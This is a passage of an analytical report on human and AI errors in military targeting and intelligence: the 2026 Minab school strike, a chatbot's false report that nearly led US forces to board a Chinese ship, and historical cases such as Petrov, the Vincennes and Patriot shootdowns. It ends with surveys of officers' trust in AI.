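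Satellite pictures show the site changing over more than a decade, while the US target record stayed the same.

| When | What happened at the site | What happened in US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The future school and the base shared one compound | The record listed a naval facility |
| 2013–2017 | Builders put up a fence, walls and separate entrances | No change |
| 2018 | Bright walls, a soccer pitch and play markings were visible | No change |
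| 2019 | The building was in use as a school | An analyst noted the changes in a separate tool |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people, apparently at play, were in the yard | No change |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school | The record still listed a naval facility |

The clearest missed opportunity was the analyst's 2019 note, which the people who built strike lists never saw because the tool that held it had no link to the main target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the main database, and that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

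Before the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the armed forces, passed the site to US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the campaign. According to The New York Times, the DIA had coded the school building as a military target, and Centcom officers used that coding to produce the strike coordinates. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

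The imagery officers used was seven years old and did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which cites a later New York Times report. This is odd, because seven-year-old imagery would date from 2019, and commercial pictures from 2018 already showed the painted walls and the soccer pitch. Perhaps the military's picture was older than reported or less sharp, or whoever looked at it expected a naval base and saw one. If the last explanation is right, a newer picture alone might not have prevented the mistake.

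CNN reported in July that the software for developing targets also carried alerts that some Iranian records were years old and needed checking. Aydogan (2026) relays the report in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, an article for the Turkish agency Anadolu. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first, leaving fixed ones like Minab until last, and had not updated every record before the strikes began. The Greek news site Sofokleous10 (2026), which also relays CNN, adds that a record with a warning needed a senior officer's approval before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders gave that approval for "expediency", according to two of CNN's three sources, who also said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

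It is unclear how informative the warning was. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so many of the records may have carried the same alert. A commander who saw it on, say, 600 of 1,000 targets would learn only that the list as a whole was out of date. Even so, the commander could have asked for new images, starting with sites near civilian buildings.

The US targeting manual provides for vetting in cases like this one but does not require it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting of the Minab site. Albergotti's sources described a further review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who noticed something odd would normally send the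 target for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite pictures taken at different times. Nobody has established whether they did so here, and their outdated information gave them little reason to.

After that, nobody could have noticed the children. A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates it is given, and the crew that launches it from a distant ship does not see the building. A pilot or drone crew can make a final check on a target's identity by looking at it, but here that check had to happen at a desk before launch.

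### Whether to blame the analysts or the software

In the days after the strike, many people blamed AI. On 12 March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what part Maven had played. Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry had already told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. A week after the letter, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence, analyse satellite photographs and build the lists.

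Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. A closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is strong evidence that the information was easy to get, but weaker evidence that AI would have used it, because somebody has to set the software to search for reasons not to strike. The computer-vision comparison already existed, but a person had to request it.

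No one has published a test of such a tool on old target lists. A test should count false alarms as well as the schools found, because most compounds change in ten years. A tool that flagged every new wall might send hundreds of sites back to staff who had already run out of time, though one that looked for playgrounds and business listings would presumably flag far fewer.

In Bloomberg's September account, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described an accumulation of smaller errors, including gaps in the intelligence about the site, a compressed schedule, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and the officials could not explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed Maven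 had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to believe a tool does things its contract does not cover.

The accounts from March and September conflict less than their headlines suggest, because relying too much on software and failing to update a database are both human errors. The difference between them is whether somebody would have checked the record without Maven. If staff looked less carefully because they assumed the software had checked, Maven contributed to the deaths without malfunctioning. If they would have trusted an old spreadsheet entry just as readily, Maven did not contribute. The second possibility is realistic. Before the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which The New York Times recalls, the CIA wrongly identified the building from outdated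 maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified it.

The experiments on automation bias don't help much with this question, because the aircraft task could not measure what people do when software gives no advice. At Minab, by Bloomberg's account, some staff treated the lack of an alert as a sign that the record was sound, which psychologists call an error of omission. CNN's report suggests instead that alerts appeared and commanders set them aside. Both could have happened if the warnings were in the target database but staff later in the process saw only a Maven entry without them. An investigator could test this by checking whether the warnings were passed to Maven with the record.

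Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. According to a person familiar with the work, it has already caught some anomalies. The change is sensible, but that account doesn't show what share of anomalies the function catches. Staff may have been mistaken in believing that Maven checked for outdated records. That belief is now reasonable, which gives them one more reason not to check themselves. Centcom could measure both effects by planting a few outdated records in exercises and counting how many are found by the software, by staff using it, and by staff working without it.

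The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, says in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that AI's part in the strike is unclear. According to an article in Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, the Defense Department is responsible, and the problem is not whether AI was in the targeting process. That seems right about who should answer for the deaths, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix, because a database without links, a misunderstood tool and a hurried commander need different remedies.

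### The missing civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon used to employ people to ask the question that nobody asked about Minab. After a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up units for civilian harm mitigation. They mapped the civilians around a target, estimated how many people would be present, and proposed ways to strike with less risk. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reported that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority.

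About 200 people once worked on the mission, and the administration eliminated around 90 percent of it. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Those officials had worked on or near the programme, so they are well informed but not neutral.

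No one from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg attributed the lack of a review to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. The second reason matters more than its coverage suggests, because even a larger team would not catch more errors if no one consulted it. The officials also said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

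A rough calculation shows how the cuts affected capacity. If comparing a target record with a recent satellite picture and a public map takes 15 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about 31 working days for one person and three for a team of ten. Analysts outside the team could also have done the checks. According to The New York Times, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of them at the military's regional and other commands. Thirty-two analysts could have finished in one eight-hour shift. Some targets would need much longer than 15 minutes, but a school with a painted playground is among the easier ones to check.

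The United States chose when to start the war, so lack of time is a poor excuse for the planners as a group, even if the officer at the last step had very little. Laurie Blank, who advised the Pentagon's general counsel from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from rushing to respond to an attack, NDTV reports.

### What the inquiries have left open

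The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. By mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Lawmakers have tried to force its release, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it.

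By early July, commanders had not ordered a more routine check either, CNN reported, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. This check is usually the third stage of battle damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the available intelligence about a strike. The first two stages, which establish whether the strike hit and damaged the intended target, took place within a week. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them and the agency's director lost his job. Sources also said that Centcom restricted the findings from the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders, who most needed the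 findings if stale records caused the error, were still launching strikes.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence to recklessness (The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from the base next door (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

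The official accounts are hard to reconcile. The UN mission says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a building that was on the target list because of an old classification. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The UN mission found no evidence of military use at the school. More than one of these accounts could be partly true, since there was an active IRGC site on the same block. But an outdated record and a false report about a commander are different intelligence failures, and preventing them calls for better databases in the first case and better checks on sources in the second.

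Leaks can't settle this. Anadolu, Sofokleous10 and Straight Arrow News all repeat a CNN report based on three people, so they don't independently confirm it. The officials close to the inquiry told Bloomberg that they could share only limited information, and officials in the DIA, Centcom and the Pentagon's leadership, as well as Palantir, may each prefer an explanation that puts the main fault elsewhere. Their agreement that the data was old is convincing, because it goes against the interests of several of them and the satellite pictures support it. The claim about over-reliance on AI has much weaker support, because it depends on what unnamed staff expected of Maven, and no one has published a message or log recording those expectations.

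Even the full Pentagon report might not reveal how many of the other 1,000 targets had equally outdated records, which is the most important question for later wars. The world learned about Minab because the building was full of children. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would have looked like a success in the damage assessment. To estimate the error rate, investigators would have to take a random sample of the first day's targets, say 100, and check each one against pictures taken just before the strike. If they found five mistakes, the likely total would be around 50, with a wide margin of error.

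### What the approvers knew and could refuse

The Lavender reviewer and the commander who approved the Minab strike both count as a human in the loop, but in very different positions.

| | Officer approving a Lavender name | Commander approving the Minab site |
|---|---|---|
| What they had | A name the software had marked, and often a voice | A record of a naval facility, with a reported warning that it was old |
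| What they lacked | The reasons for the mark, unless they looked for them | A recent picture, unless they asked for one |
| Time | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Unknown for this site, but the list existed long before the war |
| Power to refuse | Could reject a name, under pressure to supply more | Could keep the site off the list by withholding approval |
| Cost of a real check | Probably hours of work on each person | Perhaps minutes |

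On this evidence the commander had much more control, because the warning gave a specific reason for doubt, the commander's approval was necessary, and staff could probably have resolved the doubt before the war began. On Sparrow's account, someone who accepts a known risk by firing is responsible for the result, and a senior officer who overrides an alert about old data seems a clear case. This assumes that CNN's sources are right and that the person who approved the Minab record could see the warning on it. If one decision covered several hundred records, the commander may never have judged this site individually.

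An officer with 20 seconds to review each name had little control over any one of them. The important decisions came earlier, when commanders approved the list for general use after seeing a 10 percent error rate in a sample, and when they chose to attack people at home. Those commanders had time and the authority to refuse. If an inquiry assigns blame for the mistaken names, it would be unfair to start with the officers who approved individual names.

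More time would also have helped to different degrees in the two cases. At Minab, someone needed only to look at one current photograph. In Gaza, deciding whether a man who shares a WhatsApp group with militants is a militant himself may take days, and sometimes no amount of work will settle it. Probably nobody knew whether many of the people on Lavender's list were militants, and an army that wanted to check properly would have had to strike far fewer people.

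A strict rule is practical for fixed sites. A record older than a set limit, perhaps 12 months, would stay off the strike list until an analyst had looked at a new image and recorded what it showed. The reported warning system came close to this, but a senior officer could waive the check instead of ordering it. Officers should probably keep some power to waive it in emergencies, but they ought to do so one site at a time and write down the reason. That would take a few minutes per site, so a commander in a hurry might well find it quicker to request a new image.

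## Four incidents in which people believed, misread or overruled a machine

The outdated record behind the Minab strike was a human error that nobody corrected in time. In spring 2026, during the same war, a chatbot made a mistake that people caught only after aircraft had taken off. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A false report had circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

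### The Chinese cargo ship

The information about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format decision-makers are used to trusting, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

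Four people told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Ynet attributes both details to all four, which makes the details seem better supported than they are. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the error and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

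| Decision point | What happened | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Special Operations Command Pacific supplied information on the manifest | None |
| Identifying | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | None that caught the error |
| Assessing | The analyst accepted the link to a nuclear weapons programme | None that caught the error |
| Releasing | AI formatted the report and the analyst sent it out | None |
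| Acting | Forces prepared to board | Officials examined the source and stopped the operation |

CNN's sources do not mention a supervisor approving the report. If a supervisor did approve it, they missed the error. An independent review caught it because officials went back to the information behind the report. Only The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that more experienced analysts did this.

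None of these accounts explains what prompted the closer look. If staff trace the source of every report before a boarding, the military had a safeguard that worked late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, it was lucky. The ship's flag may have helped, since the prospect of a fight with China is a good reason to check carefully. A small boat with no powerful government behind it might not have received the same attention. The officials also had time to open the file before anyone got hurt, because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes a while to organise.

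The same check would have been easier before release, when one person could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest. The claim was also unusual enough to justify doubt. Suppose one ship in 50,000 carries nuclear weapons components and a chatbot wrongly reports them for one ordinary manifest in 1,000. Even if the chatbot never missed a real shipment, about 50 of every 51 such reports would be false.

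CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, which limits what anyone can learn from the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false". The chatbot may have invented an item not on the manifest, which a reader with the manifest would notice at once. Or it may have found a real item, such as a pump or a metal alloy with both civilian and nuclear uses, and given the alarming explanation for it. A reviewer could not have caught that error from the manifest alone and would have needed someone who knew what the item was for.

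It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The difference still matters for an inquiry, because a government system would probably have kept a record of the question and answer, and putting secret intercepts into a public chatbot would have been a security breach as well as an analytic failure.

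### No common procedure for checking AI-derived reports

US agencies and commands use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, and no single standard governs how they verify the output, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Similarly, The Maritime Executive reports that the armed forces have no joint guidelines on catching AI mistakes in targeting. A source familiar with current policies told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

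Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been rolling out AI tools quickly, and its January 2026 AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Intelligence officials told CNN that this puts analysts under pressure to produce more, faster. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That is plausible, but the experiments on automation bias did not compare new analysts with experienced ones, and senior people often say this about junior colleagues.

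Reports travel between organisations, and a commander who receives one cannot know which rules its author followed. The ship report combined information from one command with an analyst's work at another, then went across the military. Its readers needed common minimum rules more than a perfect rule for chatbots. There is still a case for letting each organisation set its own rules, because a unit that counts ships in satellite pictures needs different tests from one that translates calls.

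Some relevant rules existed, including ODNI's analytic standards and the December 2024 standard on citing AI-generated material, though it is unclear whether the citation standard applied to this analyst. Officials apparently learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report closely, which suggests that any disclosure in it was not prominent. Even when a citation shows that a chatbot contributed, someone still has to check whether the chatbot was right.

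A short common procedure could require a second person to open the original material and record what it showed before the release of any finding that could lead to the use of force. The report would name the AI tool and attach the passage that supports the main claim. In the ship case, that passage would have been the manifest entry. The procedure would not catch every error, but it would have forced somebody to look at the evidence before the aircraft took off.

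Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wrote that strong standards "should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that standard, just as none could promise that its analysts never make mistakes. More usefully, they also want investigators to look for significant failures of AI-enabled targeting that have never become public.

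### Petrov and the five missiles

The most famous case of a person overruling a machine happened in a bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him, writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Petrov decided within about five minutes that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

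Petrov relied mostly on what he already knew. He had learned that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense to him. He also knew that the satellite system had been rushed into service and had faults. Ground radars, operated by a different command post, showed nothing. This was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not see beyond the horizon and would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, but it grew stronger with each minute that they detected nothing.

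The case is good evidence that a person can contribute something a warning system lacks, but Petrov's main argument depended on the size of the false alarm. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario on an American warning computer showed a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's reasoning would have made that alarm more believable. The Americans dismissed it by checking the satellites and radars directly, which works however many missiles appear on the screen.

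It is hard to say how close the world came to war. Petrov could report an attack but had no authority to launch one. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that neither country would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system's data, but that describes how the rules were supposed to work. Three weeks before Petrov's alert, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, so its procedures for identifying a threat were open to doubt.

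People can also overrule a machine for sensible reasons and be wrong. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer on duty knew that American bombers were due from roughly that direction and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to bomb Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer relied on information that the equipment did not provide. If Petrov had faced a real attack, people would now cite his decision as an example of algorithm aversion.

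### The airliner and the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar and combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recordings that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but the crew had told their captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

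The mistake seems to have started when an operator reported a military transponder code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s. The recordings contain no such signal from the airliner. The investigators thought the operator's equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the shared civilian and military airport the flight had just left. Once some of the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, they misread later data to fit that belief, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

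The displays made the error easier to make. Aegis gave the aircraft's altitude as a number on a small screen and did not show whether it was rising or falling. To notice the climb, an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them during a gun battle with Iranian boats. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide.

The crew's other information was conflicting. An operator checked the airline timetable and missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. An officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and he acknowledged this. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. American intelligence had reported F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Rogers therefore had reasons to fear waiting. But the commander of the Sides, another American frigate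 nearby, saw the same aircraft on radar and judged it was not a threat.

This case gives some support to letting AI decide, since people misread correct data and produced a false report. The support is limited because Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, so nobody rejected a correct recommendation. A simple display of the altitude trend might have been enough to correct the crew, giving Rogers better information while leaving the decision with him.

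### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks incoming objects, classifies them and fires missiles at them. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery.

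The British defence ministry's board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. They checked for a friendly transponder signal and got no reply, possibly because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily compare their picture with anyone else's. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had prepared them to react to such threats but taught them little about spotting false alarms.

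The Tornado crew died even though the soldiers could have refused to fire. Almost everything the soldiers knew came from the system that had made the mistake, and they believed they were about to be hit.

Ten days later, a Patriot system classified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, one fired without an order to shoot. The officer may have meant to keep the option of firing open, but in that mode, readying the launchers allowed them to fire without further approval.

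In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, and the board reasoned that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. At that volume, even a very rare error would eventually kill someone. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so there were few real targets. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system for many years, counted 11 Patriot engagements by US units in the war. Two of them destroyed allied aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent per engagement, although the rate per aircraft observed was tiny.

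The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board regarded Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success. Removing the automation might therefore have saved three airmen but put many soldiers at risk. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That makes sense for aircraft, since a battery can often wait for another radar or a call to headquarters, but a ballistic missile may leave no time for either.

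### What four cases can and cannot establish

The two Patriot shootdowns had much in common, so the table uses only the Tornado.

| Incident | What the machine showed | What people knew from elsewhere | Time to decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning, 1983 | Five missiles (wrong) | A real attack would probably be larger; the system had faults | About 5 minutes | Petrov reported a false alarm |
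| Vincennes, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code (right) | The timetable, but also reports of F-14s | Less than 5 minutes | 290 people died |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile (wrong) | Almost nothing | About 1 minute | Two people died |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Nuclear weapons components (wrong) | The original intelligence, once officials opened it | Unknown, probably hours | Officials cancelled the boarding |

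A policy based on Petrov's case would let officers overrule their equipment, while one based on the Vincennes would call for equipment that could correct officers. Petrov and Rogers had about the same amount of time, so time doesn't explain the difference. But Petrov was not under fire and had only one question to answer.

In the three cases in which the machine was wrong, people avoided disaster when they had other information and used it. The Vincennes case shows that having the information is not enough if a crew has already decided what it is looking at. An agency designing a review can ask whether its reviewers have a second source, whether the display shows what they most need, and whether any setting lets the system act when people meant only to prepare it. It can fix such problems without knowing how common they are.

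These four incidents were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often human review works. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports US analysts sent out in spring 2026, or how many were wrong. If there were 10,000 and only the ship report nearly caused a confrontation, that single event would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. Comparing these reports with ones analysts wrote unaided would also require a count of errors in the unaided reports. Unaided analysts have made grave errors too, as with Iraq's weapons in 2002.

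A source told CNN that similar AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. This is a reason to look for more cases, but the claim includes no number of cases, and the many retellings all depend on CNN's reporting.

### Why near misses stay hidden

Disasters leave wreckage and bereaved families, and often a foreign government that wants answers. The Vincennes and Patriot cases led to official inquiries with recordings and timings. A cancelled boarding leaves little for outsiders to notice. The people involved may be embarrassed, the evidence is secret, and publishing it could expose how an agency intercepts communications. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and that US Central Command did not immediately respond.

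Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He told Hoffman that he'd had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Officers who expect to be reprimanded like this have good reason to report as little as possible.

This secrecy distorts the public record by hiding some software mistakes as well as the times when human review worked, especially when it worked early. If a second analyst had opened the manifest and deleted the claim about nuclear components, no aircraft would have taken off and CNN would have had no story.

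Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem by making reports safer to file. Since 1976, NASA has run a system that lets American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes confidentially, with some protection from penalties. An intelligence agency could keep a classified version and require staff to log every AI error they corrected before release, along with the tool, the task and how they noticed. The count would miss errors nobody noticed, and it would rise when reviewers became more careful, so managers would have to avoid treating a high number as a failure.

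## What analysts, officers and the public say

Until agencies keep such logs, outsiders must rely mostly on asking people how they regard AI in intelligence work. Researchers have interviewed analysts, put senior officials through a simulated crisis, surveyed officers and polled the public. The answers are good evidence of what people will accept and which tools they would use, but they can't show whether a tool's judgements are correct.

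### What readers want to know about AI's part in a report

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of people who read intelligence. The Alan Turing Institute carried out the research, which was commissioned by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then gave 16 senior officials an invented scenario about election security, with made-up results from a machine-learning classifier, and watched how the officials made their decisions. Fieldwork ended in January 2024.

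The officials questioned the AI's findings much harder than they usually question other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources to confirm its findings. They trusted AI more to notice that something had happened than to explain why. They would open an investigation based on its findings, but would not take high-stakes action on those findings alone. This roughly follows the cost rule, since a mistaken inquiry does much less harm than a mistaken strike.

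It is unclear how much of this caution came from the AI label, because no comparison group saw the same evidence attributed to a human source. The caution may also have been justified, since a classifier without a track record deserves more questions than an agent who has reported accurately for ten years.

A minority of the officials asked for technical detail, such as how developers had trained and tested the model. They led the discussion and left the others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Technical detail can therefore give more influence to the people who understand it without improving anyone else's judgement. Hughes and colleagues recommend a plain main text, a technical annex on request, and short expert briefings just before important meetings.

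Participants generally agreed that a finished report seldom needs more than a statement that AI contributed, because the analyst is responsible for weighing the software's error rates. Hughes and colleagues add that mentioning AI could clutter the report if it played a minor part, such as corroborating a source. Too much detail about a tool could also lead readers to give that tool extra weight.

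It can be hard to tell when AI's part is minor. In the Orsa case, software translated one phone call, which looks like clerical help, but the whole assessment depends on that translation. A better test is whether the main judgement would still hold if the software's output were wrong. An analyst can answer that in a sentence, and the reader then knows what to check.

Hughes and colleagues also propose reducing a model's error rates to measures of accuracy and consistency, and then to one rating of statistical confidence. The analyst would use this rating when choosing the report's usual terms for likelihood and confidence. One rating suits a busy minister, but it can hide how well the model works in a particular place. Maven reportedly did far worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and an average of the two success rates would have misled commanders in both places. The annex should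 at least say where the tests took place.

Disclosure could also discourage honesty. If readers are more suspicious of labelled reports, analysts under pressure to produce more have a reason to leave the label off whenever the rules are vague. An agency could check how often this happens by comparing its reports with the usage records of its AI tools.

### Doubts among practitioners

Analysts also have doubts. Dstl lists six questions that people raised with its researchers in or before 2023, including how to know whether an AI tool is any good, how to measure that, and whether showing it always takes costly experiments. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The foreword reports agreement that the US government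 lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems.

Most of the 111 respondents were serving or former US government staff, with a median of ten years' experience. They saw AI's biggest opportunities in cybersecurity and intelligence. They ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the highest military risk. In information warfare, they worried most about automated influence campaigns, followed by AI-generated intelligence products swaying policy in a crisis. When asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that exceeded its limits, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it difficult or impossible.

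The survey closed two months before CNN reported the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, so that story did not prompt these answers. But more than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project. Analysts who use chatbots daily and have never sat on a policy committee might answer differently.

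### What raises and lowers officers' trust

The best evidence on officers is an experiment that tests which features of a system people trust and which they don't. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from these colleges. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his earlier article on the same survey, *Trust but verify* (2024).

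Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, such as the technology's purpose and the number of civilians it killed. After each one, the officer rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The table gives average trust for some of the features. Figures marked "about" come from adding or subtracting the effects that Lushenko reports.

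| Feature | Lower trust | Higher trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level: 0.47 | Lowest level: about 0.78 |
| Precision | Moderate: 0.59 | Maximum: 0.70 |
| Control | Fully autonomous: 0.59 | Shared by person and machine: 0.68 |
| Regulation | None: about 0.58 | International: 0.67 |
| Purpose | Strikes: about 0.61 | Intelligence collection: 0.68 |

Civilian deaths mattered far more than any other factor in the table. Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Full autonomy lowered trust further when the purpose was a strike.

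Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism and the value of international oversight, but the data support both claims only weakly. Average trust was above neutral even for fully autonomous systems, and in this table it fell below neutral only at the highest level of civilian deaths. International regulation scored 0.67 and American regulation 0.66, a difference that was not statistically significant. Officers seem to have wanted some regulation, but not to have cared much whether it was American or international.

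One officer wanted precision above 95 percent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". Another would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is not the legal test of proportionality.

Although the article is about strategic decisions, the officers judged a technology used on a battlefield. Lushenko argues that trust probably carries over from battlefield to strategic uses. It may, but an officer who accepts an AI-guided sensor might still reject a language model's advice on whether to start a war. The survey also predates both the reporting on Lavender and the war in Iran.

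A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in American university officer training. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets if those systems contributed most to the mission. This somewhat supports the claim by CNN's sources that younger analysts trust AI tools too readily, though the cadets were rating imaginary systems and had no output to check.

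### What the public will accept

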